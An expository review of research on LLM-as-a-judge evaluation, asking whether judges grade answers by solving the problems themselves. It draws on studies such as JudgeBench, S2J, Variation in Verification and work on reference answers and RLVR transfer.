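Many answers are much easier to check than to find. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but only a moment to check. An answer key or a good set of test cases can speed up checking that would otherwise be slow. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it.

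A recent mathematical result shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. In July 2026 the AI model Fable helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which said that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be undone. The counterexample is a map of this kind that sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that one can verify it with a brief calculation but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The three points act as a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone confirm an answer without rediscovering it, so a judge with almost no chance of finding the map could still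 grade it correctly.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) showed that a small language model can judge solutions it cannot produce. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model was trained to tell valid routes from invalid ones and did so accurately, but it could not produce a single valid route. Its competence was therefore zero, and a latent solver with zero competence cannot beat chance. This refutes the idea that judging always requires solving, though unlike most judges, this model was trained specifically for the task.

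Something similar may happen with less specialised judges on hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models write solutions and then grade each step of their own work. The share of steps they graded accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so these models must have caught some of their own errors.

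Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the subject. Lu and colleagues found that checking had the clearest advantage in Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. The advantage was smaller in matrix multiplication, where there is no obvious shortcut, and on questions that depend on specialist or everyday knowledge. A model usually needs the same knowledge to check a fact from memory as to answer the question itself. But the evidence on facts is mixed, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that an earlier failure to find an advantage does not mean that none exists.

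A large reasoning gain in mathematics does not by itself show that a judge grades by solving the problem. Mathematics is where reasoning improves a model's own answers most, but it also allows many quick checks that a judge can carry out only if it has time to reason. For example, a judge grading a sum of the primes below 20 could add them up itself or notice that the answer wrongly includes 1. Either method would produce a large reasoning gain. A rubric can also make judging easier than solving, by listing what to look for.

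The model doesn't cover subjective tasks, since there is no list of k possible poems with one correct entry. Treating the two poems in a pair as the possible answers, with the preferred one as correct, makes the formula trivial. With k = 2 it reduces to AUC = c, and both sides are the rate at which the judge picks the preferred poem.

### Where reasoning should help

Under the model, for questions with a correct answer, if mistakes are spread evenly, the reasoning gain on pairs equals the improvement in solving multiplied by k/(2(k − 1)). The gain is therefore two thirds of the improvement with four options and half with free text. Supplying a correct reference answer should have the same effect as raising competence to 1.

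Reasoning should therefore help most where a quick answer is often wrong and a longer attempt is often right, as in much of mathematics. It should help little where a quick answer is reliable, or where the judge lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning. This prediction fits Zhang and colleagues' results on knowledge questions.

The gain should also vary between judges on the same problems. When Bulut raised two small models' thinking limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens on mathematics problems of intermediate difficulty, the share Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10–12%. Bulut did not test the models as judges, but if judges grade by solving, the extra thinking should make Ministral-3 much better at judging answers to those problems and change Gemma-4's judging little.

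## Do models judge best the problems they can solve?

If judges grade by solving the problem themselves, a judge should be more accurate on problems it can solve. Several studies have tested this by giving a model the same questions twice, once to answer and once to grade another answer. The results consistently show that good solvers tend to be good judges. It is much less clear that a given judge is more accurate on the questions it can answer, and this prediction matters more for the solving account.

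### Early comparisons

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) rests on an assumption close to the solving account, that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They had four models answer these questions and also judge pairs of right and wrong answers to them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, for solving and then for judging.

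| Model | Mathematics (56 pairs) | Coding (42 pairs) | All 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

(The published table gives Llama 63.3% for solving mathematics, which is not a possible score on 56 questions but is 62 out of the 98 reasoning questions. The two scores seem to have swapped places, so the table here uses the other one.)

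Overall, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated, but the sample is small, and their prompt told the judges to write their own answer first.

Judges did better than solvers in mathematics but 14 to 38 points worse in coding. One likely reason is that a judge's own answer helps less with code. If the judge has worked out that the primes add up to 77, it can reject an answer of 78 at once. But two correct programs can look very different, so a judge that has written a working program must still trace both candidate programs to find the one with the bug.

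More reasoning still helped with code. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 83% of the coding pairs correctly at low effort and 100% at high effort, while its accuracy on the knowledge pairs rose only from 63% to 68%. The coding improvement is only seven pairs, but it suggests that a judge can gain a lot from reasoning even when it can't decide between two responses by comparing their final answers.

Tan and colleagues also built a second set of pairs from questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered inconsistently. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 57% to 54% across the same two sets. The solving account predicts Claude's larger drop, but Claude was also judging its own writing, which may have lowered its accuracy for other reasons.

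Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, compare a judge without a reference answer to a student who grades an exam without the answer key. They wrote 160 new business and finance questions, with answers by human experts, and corrected the faulty reference answers in MT-Bench. Judges agreed well with experts only on questions that the judges had answered correctly themselves. This may be partly because some questions are easier both to answer and to grade.

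### Fifteen judges on easy and hard problems

*Variation in Verification* takes problem difficulty into account. It used fifteen models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems from twelve benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model tried each problem 64 times, and the paper measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all fifteen. The judges then marked a sample of all the models' answers as correct or incorrect, without a reference answer. They wrote a short explanation before each judgment, but the main experiments did not use long reasoning.

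The study reports two rates for each judge. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge approves, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A judge that approves everything has rates of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. For verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", balanced accuracy equals the AUC, which makes these results comparable with the latent-solver formula.

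**Problem difficulty** mainly affected the true positive rate, which fell on harder problems, as the latent-solver model predicts for free-text answers.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected the true negative rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from the same problems, so the judge's ability to solve them was the same. If Qwen2.5-72B had graded only by comparing final answers, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B in 83% of those cases. It is more likely that Qwen3-32B's working led it to accept them. The study found that weaker models' wrong answers more often contained contradictions, arithmetic errors or no final answer at all, which a judge can detect without solving the problem.

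**The judge's own solving ability** went with better judging overall, but the relation depended on difficulty.

| Problems (average success rate) | How judging changes as the judge's solving improves |
|---|---|
| Hard (10–30%) | In mathematics it improves at first, then levels off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%; elsewhere it hardly changes |
| Medium (40–50%) | It improves steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
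| Easy (80–90%) | It improves steadily until the judge solves about 90%, then steeply |

Differences in solving ability between individual models don't closely match differences in how well they judge. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as judges. The latent-solver formula for free-text answers would allow 80% and 70%, respectively. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and scored 75% as a judge, while a model that solved about 50% scored around 70%. Solving about 30 points more problems went with judging only about 5 points better, where the formula would allow 15. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about 10 points as judges. The study suggests that this remaining difference comes from how well they spot subtle mistakes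 by strong models.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so low scores do not contradict it. Qwen2.5-72B's result on hard problems fits it less well. If the model approved correct answers only when it could solve the problem, it would approve about 40% of them, and it could reach a balanced accuracy of 70% only by rejecting every wrong answer. Its record on Qwen3-32B's mistakes makes that very unlikely, so it must have approved many correct answers it could not reliably have found itself, either because reading a good solution helped or because it approves too readily.

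On hard language-reasoning problems, judges did worse than chance, as they might if they graded by solving the problems themselves. *Variation in Verification* explains this with three-option questions that the judge always gets wrong. If the judge compares the candidate's answer with its own, it rejects every correct answer and approves about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. The latent-solver formula gives the same figure for three options and zero competence. But a tempting wrong answer could also fool a judge that never worked out its own, and the study did not test which explanation is right.

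### Mistakes in the judge's own working

The judges' written explanations offer more direct evidence. *Variation in Verification* prompted judges to look for mistakes and didn't ask them to solve the problem, but they often worked out an answer anyway. The study examined the answers that GPT-4o wrongly rejected out of 5,000 correct ones at each level of difficulty. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked whether GPT-4o's explanation included its own solution and, if so, whether that solution contained a mistake. Such mistakes became more common as problems got harder, appearing in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

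These judges were therefore doing some solving without being told to, and wrong solutions probably caused some of the wrong verdicts. But the 39.1% figure is hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini counted even partial or implied solutions, and a judge that rejects a correct answer nearly always has to write something false about it, so some of the "solving mistakes" may just be bad criticisms. The study also gives no matching figure for correct answers that GPT-4o approved, so it is unclear how much more often a solving mistake appears when the verdict is wrong. In the other 60.9% of wrongful rejections on hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found no solving mistake.

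In an appendix, the study repeats part of the analysis with two reasoning judges, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Like the ordinary judges, they approved more correct answers on easier problems and missed mistakes by strong models more often than mistakes by weaker ones. They also rejected more wrong answers as problems got easier, which the ordinary judges did not. A judge with time to reason may reach a firm answer of its own on an easy problem, which would make it harder to persuade of a wrong one. This would fit the solving account well, but a judge that used the time to check each line might show the same pattern.

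### Holding the candidate's correctness fixed

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, examined eleven judges question by question across 21 tasks, including school mathematics, college-level multiple choice (MMLU Pro) and chat. The judges marked each answer from three mostly weaker models as correct or incorrect.

At first, the link between solving problems and judging them looks very strong. Models that answered more questions correctly were usually better judges, and each judge did far better on the questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8 on those questions and 32.7 on the rest. F1 combines the share of approved answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge approves.

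A judge that approves every answer without reading it could produce almost the same gap. Suppose 80% of the candidate answers are correct on the questions the judge can solve, because those questions are easy, and 20% are correct on the others. Approving everything then gives an F1 score of 88.9 on the first group and 33.3 on the second. Real judges also tend to approve too many answers. On MMLU Pro, the share they approved was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

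To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together once a third is held fixed. In an invented example, a judge grades 200 answers, half of them correct. It grades 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones accurately, whether or not it can solve the question.

| Candidate's answer | Right verdicts where the judge solved the question | Right verdicts where it did not |
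|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Wrong | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 88 of 120 (73%) | 42 of 80 (53%) |

In every row except the bottom one, the judge's verdicts are equally good whether or not it solved the question. The bottom row shows a 20-point advantage for solved questions only because the judge solved more of the questions that the candidate also got right.

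Let G record whether the judge answers the question correctly, J whether its verdict is right, and A whether the candidate's answer is correct. The partial correlation is

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

In the example, r(G,J) is 0.21, r(G,A) is 0.41 and r(J,A) is 0.52. Since 0.41 × 0.52 is also 0.21, the numerator is zero and so is the partial correlation.

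Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations in detail, covering eleven judges on MMLU Pro, school mathematics and a set of writing tasks. Twenty-five were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. The school mathematics figures mean little because the judges solved nearly every problem, so there were few failures to compare. On MMLU Pro, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

Those values are low for a judge that grades by solving. If half the candidates are correct and the judge solves the same share of questions in both halves, a judge that always goes by its recorded answer should have a partial correlation of about 0.7. But the measured values probably understate the link between solving and judging, because Lin and colleagues recorded one answer per question and then prompted the judge to solve the question again while grading. On a question that a model gets right half the time, its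 earlier answer is a poor predictor of the one it reaches while grading.

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) shows why it matters to hold fixed whether the candidate solution is correct. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had to find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there was none, and were 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on problems they had solved. But they judged 73–97% of the flawless solutions correctly and only 5–10% of the flawed ones, so their overall accuracy depended mostly on how many solutions were flawless. The scoring also looks unreliable. GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of one set of competition problems, which is suspiciously low, and in one example GPT-4 described the right error but was marked wrong for giving the wrong step number.

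### Showing judges their own answers

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer, labelled as a reference answer. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were now above 0.5. If the judges had already been grading by that answer, seeing it again should have changed little. (The label may have mattered too, since the prompt did not say that the reference answer was the judge's own.)

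The increase in correlation varied by task. It was about 0.26 on school mathematics, 0.29 on MMLU Pro and 0.52 on writing. In the writing tasks, "answering" meant choosing which of two replies people had preferred, and "judging" meant deciding whether another model had chosen correctly. A judge that can see its own choice only has to check whether the other model made the same one, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. These tasks also don't test whether good writers are good judges of writing, because the judges did no writing.

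A stronger link did not always mean better judging. On MMLU Pro, the method outperformed ordinary grading only for judges that answered more than about half the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct candidate because the two don't match, so it will sometimes judge better by ignoring its own answer.

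Models can also misjudge answers to problems they can solve. In Lin and colleagues' data, even strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only about 60% on MMLU Pro when they had solved the question and the candidate had not. *S2J* (2025) calls this failure the "solve-to-judge gap".

### Other reasons why good solvers judge well

A larger or better-trained model is usually better at most things, including following long arguments, doing arithmetic and obeying instructions. It therefore tends to be both a better solver and a better judge, even if it never solves anything while judging. This could produce the correlation above 0.9 on medium problems, which was measured across models of very different sizes.

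Within a single model, question difficulty can make solving and judging correlate, just as it inflates a pooled AUC. Chen and colleagues avoid this by comparing answers to the same question, but this comparison does not show how a judge reaches its verdict.

Skill at checking may also help models solve problems. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If reasoning models solve more problems partly because they check their work, the same skill could make them better judges even when they don't solve the problem first. Reasoning would then improve solving and judging in the same subjects, which the solving account also predicts.

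Among Lu and colleagues' 21 judges, the better solvers were more accurate overall, but they approved more wrong answers from themselves and related models and only slightly fewer from unrelated models. Models also approved more wrong answers from themselves and related models after reasoning training.

A more informative comparison would have one judge grade the same answer many times and check whether its verdict is right more often when its own working reaches the correct result. This would hold the question, the answer and the judge's general ability constant. The analysis of GPT-4o's explanations in *Variation in Verification* comes closest, but it covers only correct answers that the judge rejected.

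## Experiments that give, swap or demand a reference answer

A more direct way to test the solving account is to change the answer that the judge has in front of it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports an early experiment of this kind. GPT-4 often misgraded mathematics questions, which the paper attributed to judges not knowing the correct answers. The researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, then showed it that solution as a reference answer while it graded. Its failure rate fell from 70% to 15%, so it could evidently find many of the correct answers itself. The paper also proposed a simpler prompt that tells the judge to answer the question itself before grading. Solving the problem separately has the advantage that the judge has not yet seen anyone else's mistakes.

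*LiveBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo made far too many errors on competition mathematics and logic puzzles to judge them reliably, but said that a judge with the correct answer could "of course" tell whether a response was right.

### Giving the judge the correct answer

*S2J* tested this exception on twelve judges, using pairs of answers in which one was right and one was wrong. With the correct answer in the prompt, the six judges with 32 billion parameters averaged 92.6–96.5% accuracy and the six with 7 billion averaged 82.6–91.5%. Without it, the larger judges averaged 67–82% and the smaller ones 60–70%.

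Two of the larger judges, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, are useful to compare because they derive from the same model. The second learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | Ordinary judge | Reasoning judge | Ordinary judge with the answer | Reasoning judge with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.0 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
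| College-level multiple choice (MMLU Pro) | 70.9 | 78.9 | 95.1 | 94.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 56.3 | 66.0 | 92.8 | 92.6 |

The reasoning judge's lead disappears once both judges have the correct answer, as the solving account predicts. A small remaining lead might not show when scores are this close to 100%, but the 7B versions of the two models scored lower and were still almost equal, at 82.6% and 82.9%.

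The table also suggests why the benefit of reasoning varies by subject. In mathematics, the reasoning judge did 20 points better than the ordinary one, and giving the ordinary judge the correct answer improved its result by 23 points. In graduate science, the gains were 10 and 37 points. Long reasoning can provide most of the benefit of an answer key in mathematics, but much less of it when the judge lacks the necessary knowledge.

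A reference answer would help almost any judge, but judges given one still make some mistakes. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, a judge with the reference answer agreed with people on 278 of 300 answers, wrongly rejecting 15 and wrongly approving 7. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5-mini, given the correct answers to questions about medical images, agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 free-text replies.

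### Problems that judges can solve but still misjudge

*S2J* also had the judges solve the problems themselves. On average, they chose the wrong candidate on 14–37% of the problems they had solved, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In one example, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on the graph of y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 and y = 7 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own. But as a judge, it praised a candidate that had wrongly halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and criticised the one that had found (8, 2).

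Some of the "solved" problems were probably lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32% of the four-option science questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so it may have known few of the answers. Lucky guesses are much less likely in mathematics, where the answers are not multiple choice, but the model still misjudged 34% of the mathematics problems it had solved.

Reasoning seems to help judges both find more answers and use the ones they find. In mathematics, the ordinary 32B judge solved 75% of the problems and misjudged 25% of those it solved, while the reasoning judge solved 91% and misjudged 7% of those. By the latent-solver formula, the improvement in solving should have raised judging accuracy by about 8 points, but accuracy rose by 20.

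The published figures can also be used to calculate the reasoning judge's accuracy on problems it had failed to solve. In graduate science, it was right about 76% of the problems it had solved and only 42% of the others, as one would expect if its own wrong answers misled it. In mathematics, it was right about roughly 94% of both groups. It may have found the right answer to the unsolved problems on a second attempt, or seeing the two candidate answers may have helped it spot the mistake. It had failed to solve only about one in eleven of the mathematics problems, so its accuracy on those is based on few cases.

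*S2J* describes a training method, "Solve-to-Judge", that tries to make judges use their own answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs of candidate answers covering mathematics, knowledge questions and human preferences. For each pair, the model had to write its own answer before comparing the candidates, and it could earn two rewards.

- **The judging reward** was 0.5 for choosing the better candidate and 0 otherwise.
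- **The solving reward** was 0.5 for a correct answer of its own, which a program checked. On subjective tasks, a separate reward model scored the judge's answer and both candidates. The judge earned 0.5 if its score was closer to the preferred candidate's than to the other's. If the reward model itself ranked the two candidates wrongly, the judge got no solving reward for that pair.

The total reward was the sum of the two. Training cut the share of solved problems that the model misjudged from 37.3% to 21.1%, and raised its average accuracy on four judging benchmarks from about 67% to 72.7%. The researchers also trained versions with each reward alone. The table gives the results in per cent.

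| Training reward | Accuracy on checkable pairs | Accuracy on human preferences | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solving only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Judging only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Both | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

Rewarding the model only for its own answers made it a worse judge, so practice at solving is not enough to make a better judge. Adding the solving reward to the judging reward improved judgments more on checkable pairs (3.0 points) than on human preferences (1.6 points).

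It is less clear that the model learned to base its verdicts on its own answers. The reward did not require this, because the model could earn either half of it without the other. Any general improvement in judging would also reduce the share of solved problems it misjudged. A better test would be whether the trained judge makes more mistakes when its own answer is wrong, but *S2J* does not report this.

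The choice of training problems also mattered. Training with both rewards on mathematics alone lowered the model's accuracy on human preferences from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding knowledge questions raised it to 59.8%, and adding human preferences raised it to 64.3%.

### Swapping in a wrong reference answer

A correct reference answer usually matches the answer a capable judge would give on its own, so it cannot show which of the two the judge follows. To separate them, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. For each question, they also prepared two candidate answers, one matching the correct reference and one matching the wrong reference. Thirteen judges then graded the candidates, with instructions to follow the reference they were given.

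Many judges didn't grade by the reference when it was wrong. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% when they were replaced with random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. It approved only 14% of the candidates that matched the wrong reference. In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and the candidate answer are both "Bing Russell". The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore wrong.

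GPT-4o was more accurate on SciQ when the wrong reference was plausible, scoring 77.1%. Judges accepted a wrong reference more often on facts that change quickly than on settled ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too heavily on their own knowledge.

These results show that judges bring their own beliefs to grading even when told to use another answer, but not that they always work out an answer and compare it with the candidate's. A judge could reject "Bing Russell" just because the name doesn't belong in *The Jungle Book*.

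Another experiment complicates the explanation. Lee and colleagues selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The judge was about equally accurate with either reference. They take this to mean that judges follow a reference that agrees with their beliefs. But the original reference conflicted with the judge's belief on these questions, and the judge followed it about as well. Perhaps judges override a reference only when they are confident in their own answer, and they were less confident on these questions.

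Reasoning judges were much better at following the reference. When SciQ questions came with random wrong references, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B approved 15% of the candidates that matched the reference, while the reasoning version approved 94% and GPT-5 approved 99%. Reasoning seems to have helped the judges follow the instructions here. If it only helped them work out their own answers, it might have made them more likely to rely on those answers instead of the reference.

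Asking an ordinary model to write out some reasoning was less reliable. It made GPT-4o better at following plausible wrong references on all four datasets, but worse at following random ones on three. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this prompt had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference.

The solving account also predicts that a wrong reference answer will mislead a judge. GPT-5 approved nearly all the false answers that matched a wrong reference, but it had been instructed to approve answers that matched. A fairer test would offer the wrong answer as a suggestion and ask the judge which candidate is correct.

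### Showing the judge the candidate's reasoning

If a judge only compared final answers, seeing the candidate's reasoning would not change its grades. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this by having judges grade the same answers with and without the candidate's chain of reasoning. The judges replied, without any reasoning of their own, "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not.

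The table shows results for Qwen3-8B's answers to a set of factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Each cell gives the percentage first without and then with the candidate's reasoning.

| Judge | Answers approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 58.2 → 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 → 79.0 | 54.0 → 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 74.0 → 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 63.4 → 76.2 |
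| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 75.8 → 84.0 |

The weaker judges approved more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude used it to catch mistakes. But reasoning could also mislead the strong judges. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, 46.4% were correct, and seeing its reasoning raised GPT-4o's approval rate from 53% to 92%. The share of correct verdicts fell from 88% to 52% for GPT-4o and from 90% to 56% for Claude.

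Weaker judges had the same problem in mathematics. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Qwen3-14B approved 64% of them without the reasoning and 94% with it, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 56%. On easy school problems, approving more answers looked like an improvement because about 94% of the answers were correct.

Tu and colleagues then put four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the candidate's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the final answers were unchanged. Putting the same statements at the end lowered it only to 39%. These judges were responding to how the reasoning was written as well as to the answer.

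This is hard to reconcile with the latent-solver model, in which a verdict depends only on whether the judge's answer matches the candidate's. The model could still hold if the candidate's reasoning changes the judge's own answer. The judge would then tend to repeat the candidate's mistakes, which would help explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted so many of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers in *Variation in Verification*. But Tu and colleagues required immediate verdicts, so their judges had little chance to solve anything. A reasoning judge might be better at resisting a persuasive but faulty argument, but they didn't test this.

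### Reference answers for open-ended tasks

On an open-ended task, the reference can be an example of a good answer instead of the correct one. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven open models as judges, on 1,385 pairs of answers that people had already compared. The tasks included following instructions, holding conversations, summarising documents and rewriting text. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote most of the reference answers.

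| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Improved prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Judge's own answer as the reference | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with the same prompt | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

Adding a reference alone did little. Judges improved much more when the prompt also told them to check facts against the reference, compare how closely each candidate matched it and mark down extra material. They scored 5.4 points higher with this prompt than with the improved prompt that had no reference.

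The benefit also depended on how good the reference was compared with what the judge could write itself. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own references, scoring 87.6% with them and 86.8% without. In a smaller test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.2% with no reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7B model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

Strong judges may still benefit from better references than they can write. In a test by Shi and colleagues on deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% when a human expert corrected some of the references it had written. This is weak evidence because the expert corrected only 23 references, all for pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, where a changed verdict could only raise its score.

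These results could support a broader solving account, in which a judge imagines a good response and prefers the candidate closer to it. Such a judge would need a better example only if it couldn't write one itself, which fits GPT-4o's lack of improvement. But the reference might instead help with the checkable parts of each task, such as getting a fact right or obeying a length limit, which the original solving account already covers.

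The choice of test items favours the second explanation. Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open-ended questions out of one dataset, partly because they were more subjective, and kept only summaries on which all annotators agreed. Many of the remaining tasks, such as extracting information or answering questions about a passage, have answers that a judge can largely check.

The researchers also had two small models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, each judge its own answers and learn from the verdicts. Both models ended up better when they judged with references. The advantage was substantial in code and mathematics, while on creative tasks it was considerable for the Llama model and smaller for the Qwen one. Another AI judge gave the scores, so they don't show whether people would prefer the creative work.

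A reference can even hinder a judge on matters of taste. If GPT-4o's example of a goldfish poem rhymes in couplets, a judge that looks for the closest match will favour another poem in couplets over a funny one, whatever the reader prefers. Shi and colleagues found that references raised the rate of agreement among the eleven judges from 77% to 81%. On a subjective task, that could simply mean that the judges all favoured answers resembling GPT-4o's.

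A reference answer therefore matters most where answers can be right or wrong. On checkable questions, a correct reference gives judges most of the accuracy they can reach, yet they often fail to use answers they could have worked out themselves. In 2023, GPT-4 graded mathematics much better when it had its own solutions to compare with, but on these mostly open-ended tasks, judges gained only about one point from writing their own answers first.

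## Does training on checkable problems improve judgment of open-ended answers?

According to the transfer account, RLVR improves a model's judgment only on problems like those it has practised. Researchers can test this by changing a model's training, but the cleanest experiment so far is about whether training on checkable problems helps a model write open-ended answers, not whether it helps a model judge them.

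### Writing open-ended answers

Comparisons between RLVR and training on human preferences usually change both the prompts (mathematics or chat) and the source of the rewards (a checking program or a reward model). If the model trained on preferences is better at conversation, either difference could be the reason.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model not yet trained as an assistant, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects (mostly science), or chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

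The table gives results on MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 everyday instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares each response with one by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for response length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
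| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier ("Math-RLVR") and training on chat with a reward model ("Chat-RM") produced almost equal scores on MATH500, but the Chat-RM model won twice as often on AlpacaEval 2. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, so the Chat-RM model improved at mathematics with very little practice. It probably had most of the skill already, since training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising with more prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 to 61.2 with 5,000.

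Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Math-RLVR raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, nearly half of Chat-RM's improvement. More checkable training would probably not have closed the gap. Math-RLVR had already reached 27.2 a third of the way through training, and General-Reasoner-4B, which learned from 46 times as many web questions with a verifier, scored 30.3.

The choice of reward mattered little on mathematics prompts, where the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and more on web questions, where it added 12.7. Yin and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward matters mainly when responses can differ in more than their final answer.

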